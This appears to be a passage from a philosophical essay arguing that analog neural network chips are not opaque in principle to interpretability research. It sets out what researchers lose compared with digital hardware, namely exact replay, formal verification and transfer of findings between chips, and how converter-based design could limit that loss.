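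Physics provides better evidence against the first premise. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Yet physicists understood a good deal about both without tracking any molecules or ever repeating an experiment on the same arrangement of them.

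A smaller example of the same point comes from neuroscience, where Fetsch and colleagues found a causal role for a group of neurons even though no two trials were identical. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes taking methods from mechanistic interpretability back to neuroscience, where recordings are noisy. This would be pointless if the methods required exact access.

The first premise is therefore false as it stands. A weaker version is more plausible, namely that researchers can understand a network's internals only if they can find the physical quantities that carry the relevant information, measure them well enough, and change them to see what happens.

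### A device that might stay opaque

Some analog devices could fail even this weaker requirement. An example would be a disordered material with a hundred million elements and twelve electrical contacts, which learned its task in place by a rule that used whatever the material happened to do. Its elements would be so strongly coupled that changing one affects many others, and its dynamics would be chaotic, so tiny differences would grow quickly.

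Each of these difficulties has a remedy, but here the remedies interfere with one another. The researcher could add contacts, but in a strongly coupled material they might change the behaviour she wants to explain. She could build a second device with more contacts, but it would not have the same quirks. She could fit a digital model to the signals at twelve contacts, but many other models would fit equally well. Chaos could hide the effect of a patch even when she averages over many runs. Cutting the device open to image it would prevent her from running it again.

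Reliable behavior limits how opaque a device's internals can be. Suppose a device receives one of two equally likely inputs, the input ends, and the device later reports which one it was with 99% accuracy. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, the device's physical state at every moment in between must carry at least 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of information about the input. So however chaotic the device is, some physical difference between the two cases survives the noise on nearly every run.

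This guarantees that there is something to find but doesn't locate it. The difference may be spread over millions of elements, or stored in a quantity that can't be measured through any contact. Thompson and Layzell could not find where a far simpler device stored the length of a pulse.

Chaos creates one form of opacity that better instruments could not remove. Because fresh noise enters throughout a run and grows, no measurement at the start would let a researcher predict the run's whole course. In Schliesser's terms, this opacity comes from physical reality and not from costs. But it concerns single runs. Climate scientists similarly can't forecast the weather on a particular day decades ahead, but they can estimate and partly explain how average temperatures will change.

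The mechanism behind the device's reliable behaviour is hidden because current instruments are inadequate. No known law of physics prevents someone from measuring small voltages throughout a working material without disturbing it much, but nobody can do so today for a device of this size. The device is thus opaque in Humphreys's weaker sense, and may remain so for decades. That may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on such a device this year. Whether it is also opaque in his stronger sense depends on whether a person's "nature" includes the instruments she could build, which his definition leaves open.

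### What is lost in milder cases

Even on an analog chip with readable weights and plenty of contacts, researchers lose three abilities they have on a digital machine that repeats its computations exactly.

An investigator can't replay a past decision made by an analog chip. After an accident with a digital system, she can load the saved weights and input and watch the same error happen again. With an analog chip, she can only measure how often that input produces the error, and by then the chip may have drifted. She can recover part of what happened if the chip's signals were being recorded at the time. A chip with ten layers of 1,000 signals, each stored in 8 bits, produces 10 kilobytes per run, or 1 gigabyte per second at 100,000 runs per second. The record would show the signals in the run that went wrong, but not which cells had fluctuated to produce them.

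When a network's weights are known exactly, a researcher can sometimes prove that no input within a given range changes its answer. On an analog chip, the weights are known only approximately, so the proof has to cover every set of weights that the measurements allow. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 signals of size 1, each multiplied by a weight that may be wrong by up to 0.01. If all the errors point in the same direction, the output can shift by as much as 10. A proof that covers this case works only for outputs more than 10 away from the threshold.

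If the errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.18, and an answer that is 1 away from the threshold would be wrong on fewer than one chip in a million. This assurance is good but statistical, and it fails if the errors are related. Read noise weakens the proof further, because if the noise has no strict upper limit, no margin covers every run. Drift also means that any result holds only for a limited time.

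Researchers who study analog chips can't assume that a finding about one chip holds on another. Haugeland points out that a machine can copy digital types perfectly, so an explanation of one copy of a digital model applies to every copy that runs in the same way. With analog chips, a researcher has to test a sample. If her explanation holds on all 30 chips she tests, she can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of the rest. To lower this limit to 1%, she would have to test about 300 chips without a failure.

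Errors accumulate when weights are copied from one chip to the next. If every transfer adds an independent error of 3% to each weight, the total error after ten transfers is about 9.5%. Engineers can avoid this accumulation by measuring the first chip once and programming all the others from that digital record. But this transfers only the quantities they measured, so the copies will lack any other quirk that the first chip relied on.

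### How each side could reply

There appears to be no published defence of the claim that analog neural networks are opaque in principle. The nearest arguments are weaker. Kiener and colleagues argue only that analog systems are more opaque than digital ones, and Wright and colleagues question whether reverse engineering their glass devices is practical. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, hold that the computation can't be separated from its hardware. That doesn't imply that an observer can't study it there. Biologists study living animals even though the animals' knowledge will die with them.

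A defender of opacity could argue that we have no complete list of the quantities that affect an analog device's behavior. However many measurements a researcher makes, she can't be certain that the device doesn't also depend on something else, perhaps only for an input she hasn't tried. A digital machine removes this doubt about the hardware.

The opponent can answer that scientists understand many natural systems without ever having such a list. They can add that running each input twice would show how much of the output an explanation misses. Neither reply tells us how the device will behave on an input nobody has tried. Digital networks also behave unexpectedly on untried inputs, but researchers can sometimes prove that a digital network will not fail in a particular way.

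Engineers could settle part of the dispute through design. Beisbart mentions Julian Newman's argument that developers can avoid the opacity of simulations by constructing their software appropriately. The equivalent for analog hardware would be to place converters between modules, as many accelerators already do between layers. The physics within a module could then influence later modules only through digital numbers. This works only if the modules don't affect each other in other ways, such as through heat or a shared power supply, so engineers would have to test for those too. The converters would also bring back the ADC wall.
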